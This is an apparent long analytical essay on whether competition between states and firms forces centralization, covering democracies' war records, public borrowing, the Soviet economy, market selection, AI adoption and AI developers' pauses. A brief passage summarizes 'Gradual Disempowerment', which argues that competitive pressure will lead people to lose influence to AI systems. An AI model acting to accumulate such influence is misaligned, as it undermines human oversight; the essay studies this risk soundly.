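Reiter and Stam give two reasons why democracies tend to win wars. An elected leader who loses a war will probably lose office, and open debate exposes bad plans, so democracies start wars only when they are likely to win. Their soldiers also show more initiative in battle. Reiter and Stam reject the idea that democracies win because they are richer or get more out of their economies.

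The 93 percent win rate is striking because states that start wars usually win much less often. Lindley and Schildkraut found that they won more than 70 percent of the time before 1900 but only about a third of the time since 1945. The 93 percent figure rests on just 15 cases, though. Countries with a true win rate of 75 percent would win at least 14 out of 15 about 8 percent of the time.

The right-hand column matters more for competitive selection, because a democracy that chooses its wars wisely may have an excellent record and still be unable to stop a strong neighbor. When attacked, democracies did considerably better than dictatorships, though they lost more than a third of the time. Reiter and Stam's earlier article *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (1998) also found an advantage for democracies under attack, but a weaker one than for democracies that attacked first. An advantage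 among the countries that had the least choice suggests that careful choice of wars is not the whole explanation.

Mature democracies seldom fight each other, as Ginsburg (2014) notes in *War and Constitutional Design*, so nearly all their wars have been against other kinds of government. Their record in war is therefore unusually relevant to whether war has weeded democracies out. War plainly hasn't done so, but it is less clear that they survived because they were democracies.

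### Whether democracy caused the victories

The political scientist Michael Desch thinks it mostly wasn't. In *Democracy and Victory* (2002), he reran both tests with updated data and found that democracies had won 23 of 28 wars and the more democratic side had won 36 of 51. He then removed wars he considered unfair tests, including those in which one side was far stronger, one side had much more at stake, or a non-democratic ally supplied most of the winning side's strength. The more democratic side had won 12 of the remaining 21 wars.

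A side with even odds in each war would win at least 12 of 21 a third of the time. But a side with a true winning rate of 71 percent, the rate in the full set of 51 wars, would win 12 or fewer about 13 percent of the time, so Desch's smaller sample is weak evidence either way. His regressions have the same problem. The estimated effect of democracy was almost identical in all 197 cases (0.0359) and in the 34 cases he thought fair (0.0364). The effect lost statistical significance in the smaller set because the margin of error more than doubled.

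In replies published in International Security, Lake said that Desch's design was not a fair test, and Reiter and Stam objected that he dropped so many cases. Dropping lopsided wars makes sense for testing whether democracy helps a country of a given size and wealth. But if democracy makes countries richer or wins them allies, dropping those wars leaves out part of its advantage. Desch says that lopsided wars should count if someone can show that the type of government produced the mismatch.

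Desch's better argument is that a few countries did most of the winning. Britain, Israel and the United States account for 56 percent of the cases involving the most democratic states and 75 percent of those states' victories. Britain has won 81 percent of its wars since 1648 and 89 percent since 1815, so it was winning long before most British people could vote. Desch suggests that wealth and a safe location made Britain both victorious and democratic. France, which was poorer and more exposed, won 58 percent of its wars and had a much less stable democracy. But Britain's parliament controlled taxation for most of this period, from 1689 onward, so Britain may have benefited from limits on its rulers well before it became a democracy.

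The results also depend on how draws are treated. In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies*, Downes (2009) counted draws as outcomes and put countries that joined a war later in a separate group. He found that democracies no longer had a statistically significant advantage, whether or not they had started the war. His main example is Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson's senior officials expected escalation to lead to a long and costly stalemate. Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he thought withdrawal would cause a backlash among voters and ruin his domestic program.

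Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, answers that Vietnam is an exception, and Downes does not claim such cases are common. In the other disputed cases, including Israel's wars of 1956, 1967 and 1982, Reiter finds that the decision to attack was popular and had the opposition's approval. He concedes that secrecy is a problem for his theory, because governments often have to plan attacks in secret, which prevents the open debate that is supposed to expose bad plans.

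In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long looked at battles instead of wars, since a determined country can win a war while fighting badly. The Soviet Union beat Finland in 1940 but lost more than five men for every Finn. Biddle and Long measured attackers' casualties against defenders' in 223 twentieth-century cases. When they controlled only for numbers and equipment, the more democratic side did better. After they also controlled for schooling, recent coups and the majority religion (a rough stand-in for culture), democracy was associated with worse results. The share of the variation they could explain rose from 4 to 42 percent.

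The reversal depends heavily on the religion variables. When Biddle and Long dropped them, democracy had no significant effect. The two most influential religion variables compare the United States with Japan and North Korea, and Israel with its Arab opponents, so "culture" could mean almost any difference between those countries. The data are also poor. In one early check, reviewers found errors in 67 percent of the values they examined, though the US Army later revised the data. In *Measuring Military Effectiveness* (2017), Cochran and Long built a new set of casualty ratios for wars since 1816 and found no significant advantage for democracies.

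Biddle and Long leave the question open, because democracy may itself lead to better schools and fewer coups. There is some reason to think it leads to fewer coups. A ruler who fears the army has a motive to weaken it. According to a summary in Chicago Policy Review, *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, Narang and Talmadge find that governments that sow distrust in their armed forces, or use them heavily in domestic affairs, are more likely to be defeated in war. Elected leaders have less reason to do this, since they expect to lose office through elections rather than coups.

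Democracies have clearly won wars more often than other states, but the evidence that their soldiers fight better is weak. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (Graham, Gartzke and Fariss, 2015) found that democracies fight in larger coalitions, and that coalition size accounts for most of their advantage. Their coalitions may be larger because victors can more easily share the gains democracies fight for. A democracy without allies may therefore not have the same advantage.

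### How limits on rulers made loans cheaper

Easier borrowing gave some states an advantage long before there were modern democracies, because their rulers' power was limited. Early modern governments could not pay for a long war out of current taxes, so they had to borrow. A king with unlimited power was a risky borrower, since nobody could make him repay. Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast argue in *The Democratic Advantage* (2003) that a parliament solved this problem. If lenders are well represented in the assembly that controls taxes, the ruler cannot easily cheat them, so they will lend more and at lower interest.

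A government that can spare £3 million a year for interest can carry a debt of £100 million at 3 percent but only £50 million at 6 percent. The lower rate lets it pay for more soldiers or keep the same number in the field for longer.

The Dutch Republic's long war with Spain fits the argument. The province of Holland paid about 8 percent interest on its debt around 1600 and 4 percent by 1655. Philip II of Spain ruled a far larger empire but suspended payments to his bankers in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. After he stopped paying in 1575, his unpaid troops in the Low Countries mutinied and sacked Antwerp, which drove loyal provinces into the revolt.

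Britain and France are the better-documented pair. The English government paid as much as 14 percent interest on some loans in the 1690s, but by the late 1730s it could borrow at about 3 percent. In the later eighteenth century France generally paid around two percentage points more than Britain, and it defaulted on part of its debt in 1759 and 1770. Although France had more than three times Britain's population in 1700, Britain clearly lost only one of the seven wars they fought between 1689 and 1815, the War of American Independence. Fighting that war helped bankrupt France. By 1788 Louis XVI could no longer borrow, so he had to call the Estates-General, an assembly that had not met since 1614, and the Revolution followed.

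Economic historians have cast doubt on parts of this account. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), show that British interest rates stayed high for about four decades after Parliament gained control of finance, and rose and fell with the course of the country's wars. Investors evidently took a long time to trust the new arrangement, or were responding to something else. Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth argue in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2014) that Philip II's defaults were closer to negotiated pauses in payment. His bankers mostly made money and kept lending. London and Amsterdam were also rich commercial cities, where many people would have had savings to lend under any government.

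The advantage went to countries whose assemblies could hold a ruler to his promises and were willing to tax themselves to pay the debt. Poland's nobles limited their king about as tightly as anyone in Europe, but they used their power to refuse taxes, so lenders could not count on tax revenue to repay them.

### Growth and the Soviet economy

Over decades, economic growth may matter more than cheap loans. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that a country that becomes a democracy has about 20 percent higher GDP per head 25 years later than it would have had otherwise, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The main difficulty in estimating this is that countries often become democratic during an economic crisis, so some of the later growth is just recovery. To account for this, Acemoglu and colleagues compared each new democracy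 with countries whose economies had been on a similar path.

In the model of war and taxation, a 20 percent lead raised the chance of winning an otherwise even war from 50 percent to between 55 and 63 percent, for exponents from 1 to 3. This advantage is useful but far too small to make democracy compulsory.

The estimate is also disputed. Hristos Doucouliagos and Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu (2008) analyzed 84 earlier studies and found no direct effect of democracy on growth, though they did find indirect benefits, such as better education and lower inflation. For *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* (2016), Ruiz Pozuelo and colleagues asked experts why each country had become democratic, and found that transitions with no economic cause brought no extra growth. Research on innovation is divided too. Von Knebel cites a study of 132 countries over 37 years in which autocracies were less innovative, and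 two others that found no such link. In democracy's favor, Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with the brightness of countries' lights at night, and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by as much as 35 percent. On balance, I think democracy probably brings a modest benefit, but South Korea, Taiwan and China all grew rapidly for decades without it.

The Soviet Union is the most important case of a highly centralized system that competed for decades and fell behind. At first its economy grew quickly, as planners after 1928 moved peasants into factories and put a large share of output into heavy industry. In the Second World War it produced weapons on a huge scale. Desch notes that Germany had about 85 percent of its army on the eastern front for most of the war and suffered about 75 percent of its casualties there. A dictatorship with a planned economy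 therefore did most of the fighting in the democracies' victory over Germany.

Soviet growth slowed once the country ran short of spare labor and had to rely on using its resources better. By Angus Maddison's estimates, Soviet GDP per head fell from about 36 percent of the American level in 1973 to 31 percent in 1989. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), found that military spending explained only a small part of the slowdown. After accounting for investment and education, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world. One possible explanation is Friedrich Hayek's argument that planners cannot gather what millions of people know about their own circumstances.

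In the early 1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, warned that advances in electronics were transforming conventional weapons and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. Partly for this reason, Mikhail Gorbachev later tried to loosen central planning. In this case, military competition pushed a state to decentralize its economy, though the state broke up before the reforms could work.

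The Soviet failure is better evidence against central planning than against dictatorship. China began to dismantle central planning in 1978 but kept one-party rule, and its economy has grown enormously since then.

### The size of the United States

The Israeli military historian Azar Gat thinks democracies owe their twentieth-century victories largely to luck. In *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers* (2007), he agrees that communism lost because its economy was inefficient. But Germany and Japan were capitalist, and he sees no sign that their authoritarian governments made them less efficient than the democracies. In his view, they lost because they were medium-sized countries that ended up fighting the continent-sized United States. Gat argues that without the United States, the democracies would probably have lost, and historians would now consider the authoritarian victory inevitable.

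Desch's figures for the Second World War support him.

| Winner's advantage over the loser | Iron and steel | Military manpower | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany over the western democracies, 1940 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Allies over the Axis in Europe, 1941–45 | 3.8 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Allies over Japan, 1941–45 | 13 to 1 | about even | 10 to 1 |

In World War II, the one fairly even fight between democracies and a dictatorship was the 1940 campaign in France, which Germany won within weeks. When the democracies won, their side was much larger, and in Europe that was partly because it included the Soviet Union.

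America's size was not entirely luck, however. The thirteen original states admitted new ones as equals, and the country's freedoms helped to attract immigrants and capital. The timing of its entry into the war was not chance either. Japan attacked it in December 1941, and Germany declared war on it four days later. Both decisions were disastrous for the countries that made them, and they fit Reiter and Stam's view that dictators take risks that elected leaders would avoid. Still, the United States also had a rich, thinly defended continent to expand into and no strong neighbor, and those advantages did not come from its constitution.

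The two world wars and the Cold War are a small sample, especially since the United States was on the winning side each time. Gat drew attention to China because it is authoritarian, capitalist, and larger than Germany or Japan ever was.

### Central administration without concentrated power

Much of the confusion over whether competition favors centralization arises because the word has two meanings. *Administrative centralization* means that one government can tax, count, conscript and command people across its territory. *Political centralization* means that one person or a small group decides how to use that government, and nobody else can stop or remove them. The sociologist Michael Mann made a similar distinction in 1984 between infrastructural power, a state's ability to carry out its decisions, and despotic power, the ruler's freedom to decide without consulting anyone.

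| | Ruler answers to an assembly | Ruler faces few formal checks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong central taxation and administration | Britain after 1689 | Qin, 18th-century Prussia, the Soviet Union |
| Taxation and administration mostly in local hands | Dutch Republic, Poland | 18th-century Ottoman Empire |

States with central taxation did well in war, at least for a time, whether or not their rulers faced limits. Poland and the Ottoman Empire, which lacked it, both lost a great deal of territory. The Dutch are the exception, since their provinces collected most taxes separately and still paid for a great power's army in the seventeenth century. But they could not sustain that spending. By the late eighteenth century the provinces were quarreling over who should pay, and France overran the country in 1795. In a 2009 study of European public finances, Dincecco found that governments with both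 central taxation and limits on the ruler raised significantly more revenue than those with neither.

The United States reluctantly accepted the first kind of centralization and resisted the second. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, Congress could not levy taxes. It had to ask the states for money, received only a fraction of what it requested, and struggled to pay its soldiers and foreign creditors. Many Americans had just fought a war over taxation by a distant government and did not want another such government. Supporters of the new constitution warned that a weak union would invite European interference. The constitution gave the national government its own taxes and an army, but split control of them among a president, two houses of Congress and the courts. Rhode Island held out until 1790 and joined only after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

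The case that competition forces states to build a capable central administration is therefore much stronger than the case that it forces them to accept a dictator. But most of the evidence that states can compete without a dictator comes from a period when governments needed willing soldiers, lenders and skilled workers, and had to give them some say in return. Even that need did not always limit rulers, since Qin conscripted peasants on a vast scale without giving them any say.

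Britain in the Second World War shows that a state can centralize control over daily life without centralizing political power to the same degree. The government rationed food, directed workers to jobs, and from December 1941 conscripted unmarried women. It controlled daily life more closely than most absolute monarchs had. But a revolt in Parliament had brought down Neville Chamberlain in May 1940, as Germany was invading France, and voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, while Britain was still at war with Japan.

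## Whether market competition forces firms to adopt

The British government told many firms what to make in wartime, but in peacetime most firms answer to customers and lenders instead. How far an owner can resist a new technology then depends on how quickly firms that fall behind lose sales and credit.

### Survival without calculation

Armen Alchian, one of the economists behind Waltz's comparison of states to firms, thought managers faced too much uncertainty to maximize profit. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) gives the example of thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on randomly picked roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be the next day, even though none of the drivers planned their route. Similarly, firms that happen to make money stay in business, and others copy them.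 Alchian wrote that "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability". *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2007), opens with the passage containing that line.

Friedman (1953) drew a stronger conclusion in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that firms that don't come close to maximizing their returns are unlikely to last, so economists can treat the survivors as if they maximized, whatever the managers think they are doing. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists credit Alchian with reviving their approach, while mainstream economists cherish his article as a defense of maximization.

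In Alchian's version, a firm that declines a new method survives as long as it covers its costs, whereas in Friedman's it must perform about as well as the best method allows.

Sidney Winter criticized Friedman's version in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Selection can only favor behavior that persists, so it can't favor a good policy that a firm happens to adopt one year and drops the next. Selection also requires profitable firms to expand. If the owner of an efficient mill spends the profits on a country house, the inefficient mill next door keeps its customers. And competition only selects for performance under conditions that arise, so a firm that has prospered in good times may be unprepared for a slump.

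Winter and Richard Nelson developed an alternative in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Firms in their theory follow *routines*, settled ways of producing, pricing and hiring. Firms with profitable routines grow, and those in trouble look for better ones, often by copying. The routines that survive are the best of those that firms have tried, which may be far from the best possible. Nelson and Winter simulated an economy of such firms and got trends in output, wages and capital much like those of the United States in the first half of the twentieth century. So an economy can look as the standard theory predicts even if no firm maximizes anything.

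### How strongly markets select

Productivity varies widely among firms in the same industry, which suggests that markets do not quickly remove weak firms. Chad Syverson found that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, found ratios of more than five to one in both countries. They estimated that if labor and capital were spread among plants as efficiently as in the United States, manufacturing productivity would rise by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India. Errors in the data probably exaggerate these gaps, but the gaps are too large and persistent for errors to explain them entirely.

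Roughly 8 percent of American firms with employees close each year, about twenty times the rate at which states disappeared after 1815. Most of the firms that close are small and young, and inefficiency isn't always the reason. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied makers of simple products such as concrete and sugar, where they could measure a plant's efficiency separately from demand for its output. Both affected survival, but demand mattered more. In some industries, though, selection for productivity has been strong. Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all the growth of labor productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from new stores, mostly belonging to chains, that replaced less productive ones.

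Inefficient firms survive for several reasons. A factory's owner has already paid for the building and machines, so it makes sense to keep running as long as sales cover wages and materials. Governments and banks prop up some firms. Others have loyal customers, or customers who can't easily go elsewhere. Wet concrete hardens in the truck, for example, so builders have to buy it nearby. Syverson found that where enough construction supported many concrete plants close together, the plants were more productive on average and fewer were very inefficient.

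Sometimes the better firms can't grow. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. The owners had either never heard of the practices the consultants recommended or doubted that they would be profitable. Well-run firms had not driven the others out, which illustrates Winter's objection. One reason was that owners trusted only close male relatives to manage a plant, so the number of those relatives limited how many plants a firm could run.

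A credible threat from competitors can change how firms operate faster than bankruptcies do. In the early 1980s, Brazilian mines offered iron ore in Chicago for less than local producers charged. American and Canadian mines had work rules, defended by unions, that held down output per worker. James Schmitz (2005) found that productivity doubled within a few years, largely because the mines changed those rules. This resembles defensive modernization, and the miners were plausibly reluctant to accept the changes.

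The pressure on a firm to adopt a cost-saving technology depends mainly on whether its rivals use their savings to cut prices. Suppose every firm sells a product for $100 that costs $95 to make, and a new technology cuts the cost by 10 percent, to $85.50. If the adopters keep charging $100, a firm that refuses the technology still earns $5 on each sale. But if competition drives the price down to $92, the adopters earn $6.50 on each sale while the refuser loses $3, and the technology becomes compulsory.

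### Rules that apply to every competitor

Customers' tastes can protect a firm that refuses to adopt a practice, since some people will pay more for handmade furniture or free-range eggs. But such a firm can still fail. Nineteenth-century match manufacturers used white phosphorus because it was cheap and its matches would strike anywhere, though its fumes rotted some workers' jawbones. In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a London factory that used safer red phosphorus, but its matches cost more, the factory struggled, and the manufacturer Bryant & May took it over in 1901. The law can protect all refusers at once by forbidding the practice they dislike.

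American match manufacturers had a workable substitute for white phosphorus by 1911, when the Diamond Match Company gave up its patent on one so that anyone could use it. But a firm that switched alone would still have had higher costs than its competitors. In 1912 Congress taxed white phosphorus matches so heavily that nobody could make them profitably, and it banned imports of them. American manufacturers stopped using white phosphorus, so their workers were no longer exposed to its fumes. The companies still competed hard on price and quality.

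The import ban was important because when a law binds only domestic firms, they can lose customers to foreign ones. Rules can also help firms that are already ahead, so competition to shape the rules can matter as much as competition in the market. The economist Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, credits American antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T with opening up computing and telecommunications, but warns that established companies also lobby for patent extensions and licensing requirements that keep newcomers out.

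### Firms that use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely with the question asked. The US Census Bureau asks businesses of all sizes whether they use AI in producing goods and services, and just under 10 percent said they did in August 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70 percent of firms used AI. More than 80 percent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

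Studies of workers have found larger gains from AI in some jobs than in others. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), followed about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant let them resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, who reported saving about 3 percent of their time. Both studies cover AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence about the early years of adoption than about the pressure on firms today.

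Even a 15 percent gain across a whole firm would cover only about a fifth of the productivity gap that Syverson found between the top and bottom plants in ordinary industries. A fairly efficient firm could therefore forgo it and still outperform many competitors, but a firm that was already struggling might not survive without it.

There is little direct evidence on whether refusers lose market share. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina et al., 2024) measured firms' investment in AI between 2010 and 2018 by the share of their employees with AI skills. Firms that invested one standard deviation more had about 20 percent higher sales after eight years, mainly because they developed more new products, and the gains went mostly to firms that were already large. Fast-growing firms may have hired more AI specialists because they were growing, though the study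 tried to rule this out. Even if AI caused the whole difference and the difference in growth lasted indefinitely, adopters would need about 190 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of a market by growth alone, according to the earlier formula for competitive selection. AI is spreading far faster than that, so imitation and anticipatory adaptation must account for most of its spread so far.

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 for *Resume-ing Control*. Many felt compelled to use generative AI because their superiors demanded it, because applicants were using it, or because they had to keep up their own output. Yet they reported only marginal gains in efficiency and no real improvement in the people they placed. The interviews can't show that anyone who refused would have lost a job or a client, since only recruiters who had used AI were eligible to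 take part.

Managers' claims that firms must adopt AI or perish are likewise evidence of what managers believe. Friedman compared asking businessmen to explain their decisions with asking octogenarians to explain their long lives. But even a false belief can lead firms to adopt a technology. AI can also become hard to refuse without making anyone more productive. In recruiting, for example, if applicants use AI to send out many more applications, a recruiter may need AI just to get through them.

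### AI developers as reluctant adopters

Companies that build AI seem to face much stronger pressure than companies that use it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some thought the companies should stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

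In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". This comes close to describing reluctant adopters. But executives also have reasons to blame rivals for what they would do anyway. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A leading company might gain from a slowdown that kept every company in its current position.

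The companies' actions are better evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, promising to do so only while it believed it had a significant lead. This is strong evidence of competitive pressure, because the company explicitly made its caution depend on how close its rivals were. The same month, it refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) recounts. Anthropic lost an important customer by refusing, but Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts, and in November the company completed the largest initial public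 offering on record.

In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model and paused some other work over safety concerns. Its closest rival, Anthropic, had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly, with its strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

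Anthropic made a longer delay in November, postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In an essay quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wrote that a six-week delay "is very substantial in a race" this close. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). Investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company, though one day's trading doesn't prove that they approved of it.

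A company can also decline to sell a model without giving up its benefits. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many experimental versions it never meant to release. Because models like this help build their successors, a developer that withholds one from customers loses revenue but does not necessarily fall behind its competitors. Giving up internal use would be a much more demanding test of whether a developer can hold back and stay competitive. Anthropic has taken a small step in that direction, with an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

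Competition can reward caution, because researchers are scarce and a company that frightens them may lose them to a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says the other companies almost always became more interested in that practice. This is his account of his own strategy, though Freedman's point about OpenAI's departing researchers supports it.

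Leading developers can therefore hold back for weeks, and probably for a few months, without a disaster. None has held back for a year while its rivals carried on, so nobody knows how much that would harm a developer. Their reluctance is also mainly about the speed of development. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. A developer with those views would slow down if its rivals did, but it would still build the technology.

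### From market power to political power

Competition among firms could make AI nearly universal in business without shifting any political power. For this competition to concentrate political power, the profits from AI would have to go to a few companies rather than to everyone who used it, and those companies would have to hold off imitators. They would then have to turn their wealth or their customers' dependence into influence over government, and courts, legislatures and voters would have to lose their ability to overrule the companies.

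Some evidence supports the first of these steps. The largest firms gained most in Babina's data, and AI may have large economies of scale. Frey reported in 2025 that Nvidia supplied about 92 percent of the specialized processors used to train AI models. But a lead in AI models is harder to keep, because Chinese developers publish models that anyone can run, and these have been closing the gap with the best American ones. Large companies commonly lobby governments, and one that supplied AI to a whole economy would have unusual leverage, though influencing a few laws is far from controlling a government.

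The last step, from concentrated business to concentrated political power, is missing. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government punished the company and found another supplier within hours. In the 1980s, the United States also broke up AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system. In China, according to Frey, the state steers licenses, credit and contracts towards politically reliable companies, so political power is concentrating business there more than the reverse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 surveyed experts ranked competitive dynamics and the centralization of power among the five most severe risks from AI. But they rated the two separately, and their ratings don't establish that one leads to the other.

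Markets also don't select among governments. When a company goes bankrupt, its customers move to another company under the same laws, and the government that made those laws stays in place. Rivalry between states could still constrain that government. It might decide not to break up its leading AI developer, even if it could, for fear that a rival country's developer would take the lead.

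## Whether AI would give centralized systems an advantage

A government that refuses to break up its leading AI developer because it fears a rival state has decided that the country needs powerful AI. It may still leave that AI widely distributed. Competition could therefore force states to use AI without forcing them to centralize.

### Using AI and centralizing with it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition will push firms and states to hand more decisions to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight will act more slowly than a rival that doesn't, and may become unable to compete. A country that relies on people for defense, economic development and regulation would fall behind one that gives AI more power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly predicts that an army without AI will be outmatched. It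 also argues that countries with more AI chips could outcompete the rest economically, because chips running capable AI can do the work of employees.

A country could respond to the pressure by having thousands of firms, agencies and army units each run their own AI systems, with no single authority in control. Kulveit and colleagues give governments a reason to centralize, but they list it separately from competition between states. AI officials, if a government can control them, don't take bribes, build up a following or refuse orders on principle. A ruler would value such officials even without foreign rivals, so this is weak evidence that competition forces governments to centralize. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that people in general, perhaps including politicians, will lose influence to the AI systems themselves, which is a different risk from centralization.

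Hendrycks and colleagues think states have to adopt AI but oppose nationalizing it. They point out that drones, which they expect every serious military to need, are cheap and decentralized. They also suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that person could use or lease out. People would then keep some of the leverage that workers now get from being able to strike. Dispersed control could put a country at a disadvantage in war, because if many citizens withheld their computing power, their government would have less of it than a rival that owned everything. But governments have long commandeered private ships and factories in wartime, so dispersed ownership in peacetime need not make a country much weaker in war.

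### One AI running a whole country

Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for an early design for digital money, argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that competition would favor centralization. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. A large firm can spread fixed costs, such as research, over more sales, but most firms stop growing long before they take over an economy. Dai argues that they stop because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees have their own aims, so they hide mistakes and fight over budgets, and the firm has to pay other people to watch them.

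Suppose all the workers are AIs that want only what the chief executive wants. Almost all of these costs would disappear, and the firm could keep growing. Dai saw no reason, judging by efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run everything. Some governments might foresee this, nationalize their productive resources, and put them under an AGI loyal to a leader or a small group. They would then outcompete countries that refused, unless those countries had some other advantage.

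The argument holds only if the gains from size continue up to the scale of an entire economy. Suppose each worker produces 100 a year, a firm has fixed costs of 10,000, and coordinating *n* workers costs 0.1*n*². Profit per worker is highest, at 37, when the firm has about 316 workers. If AI cut coordination costs by 99 percent, the best size would rise to about 3,160 workers and profit per worker to 94. If coordination cost nothing, profit per worker would keep rising toward 100 as the firm grew, but it would already be 97 at 3,160 workers. A country with many firms of that size would be only about 3 percent behind a country with one giant firm. The gap could be wider because some real fixed costs, such as designing chips and training AI, are enormous. Still, it is much easier to show that AI will make firms bigger than to show that one firm will outperform twenty big ones.

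Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked what countries would be competing over, since an inefficient country at peace doesn't disappear the way an inefficient firm goes bankrupt. Voters might replace its government, but competition to please voters worried him much less. He agreed that direct military competition would create the pressure Dai described.

Dai replied that inefficient countries would survive but lose resources and bargaining power, and would have little say in the long-term future. Shah answered that inefficient countries would then not be eliminated the way bankruptcy eliminates inefficient firms, so governments would have to think through the long-term effects of AI, accept Dai's reasoning, and trust it enough to act on it. Dai thought that the pursuit of power and prestige would push governments in the same direction, and recalled that many people in the West favored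 central planning when it looked as if the Soviet economy might outperform theirs. Dai conceded that this episode was also a warning against using theory to predict the future.

Shah's objection is strong as long as peace lasts. Countries have accepted a lower rank before, as the Dutch did. But a country whose rival has grown ten times richer is safe only if the rival chooses not to attack or others would come to its defense.

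Another reply to Dai is that scale matters only alongside a gap in capability. If many countries have equally good AI and can all see that a single system works best, they can all adopt one, and no country pulls ahead. This is a good answer to the fear that one country will dominate the world, but it doesn't help countries that are reluctant to centralize, because every country might then have to do so to keep up.

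### Hayek's argument against central planning

Even a perfectly loyal AI would need to know enough to run an economy. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct one efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could have that information. Much of it is local and soon out of date, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and much of it is skill that people can't put into words. Hayek therefore thought that people on the spot should make the decisions and that prices should coordinate them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, even if they never learn about the closure.

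Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens this case by turning local knowledge into data that can be transmitted and by letting a central office process far more data. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from its sales records.

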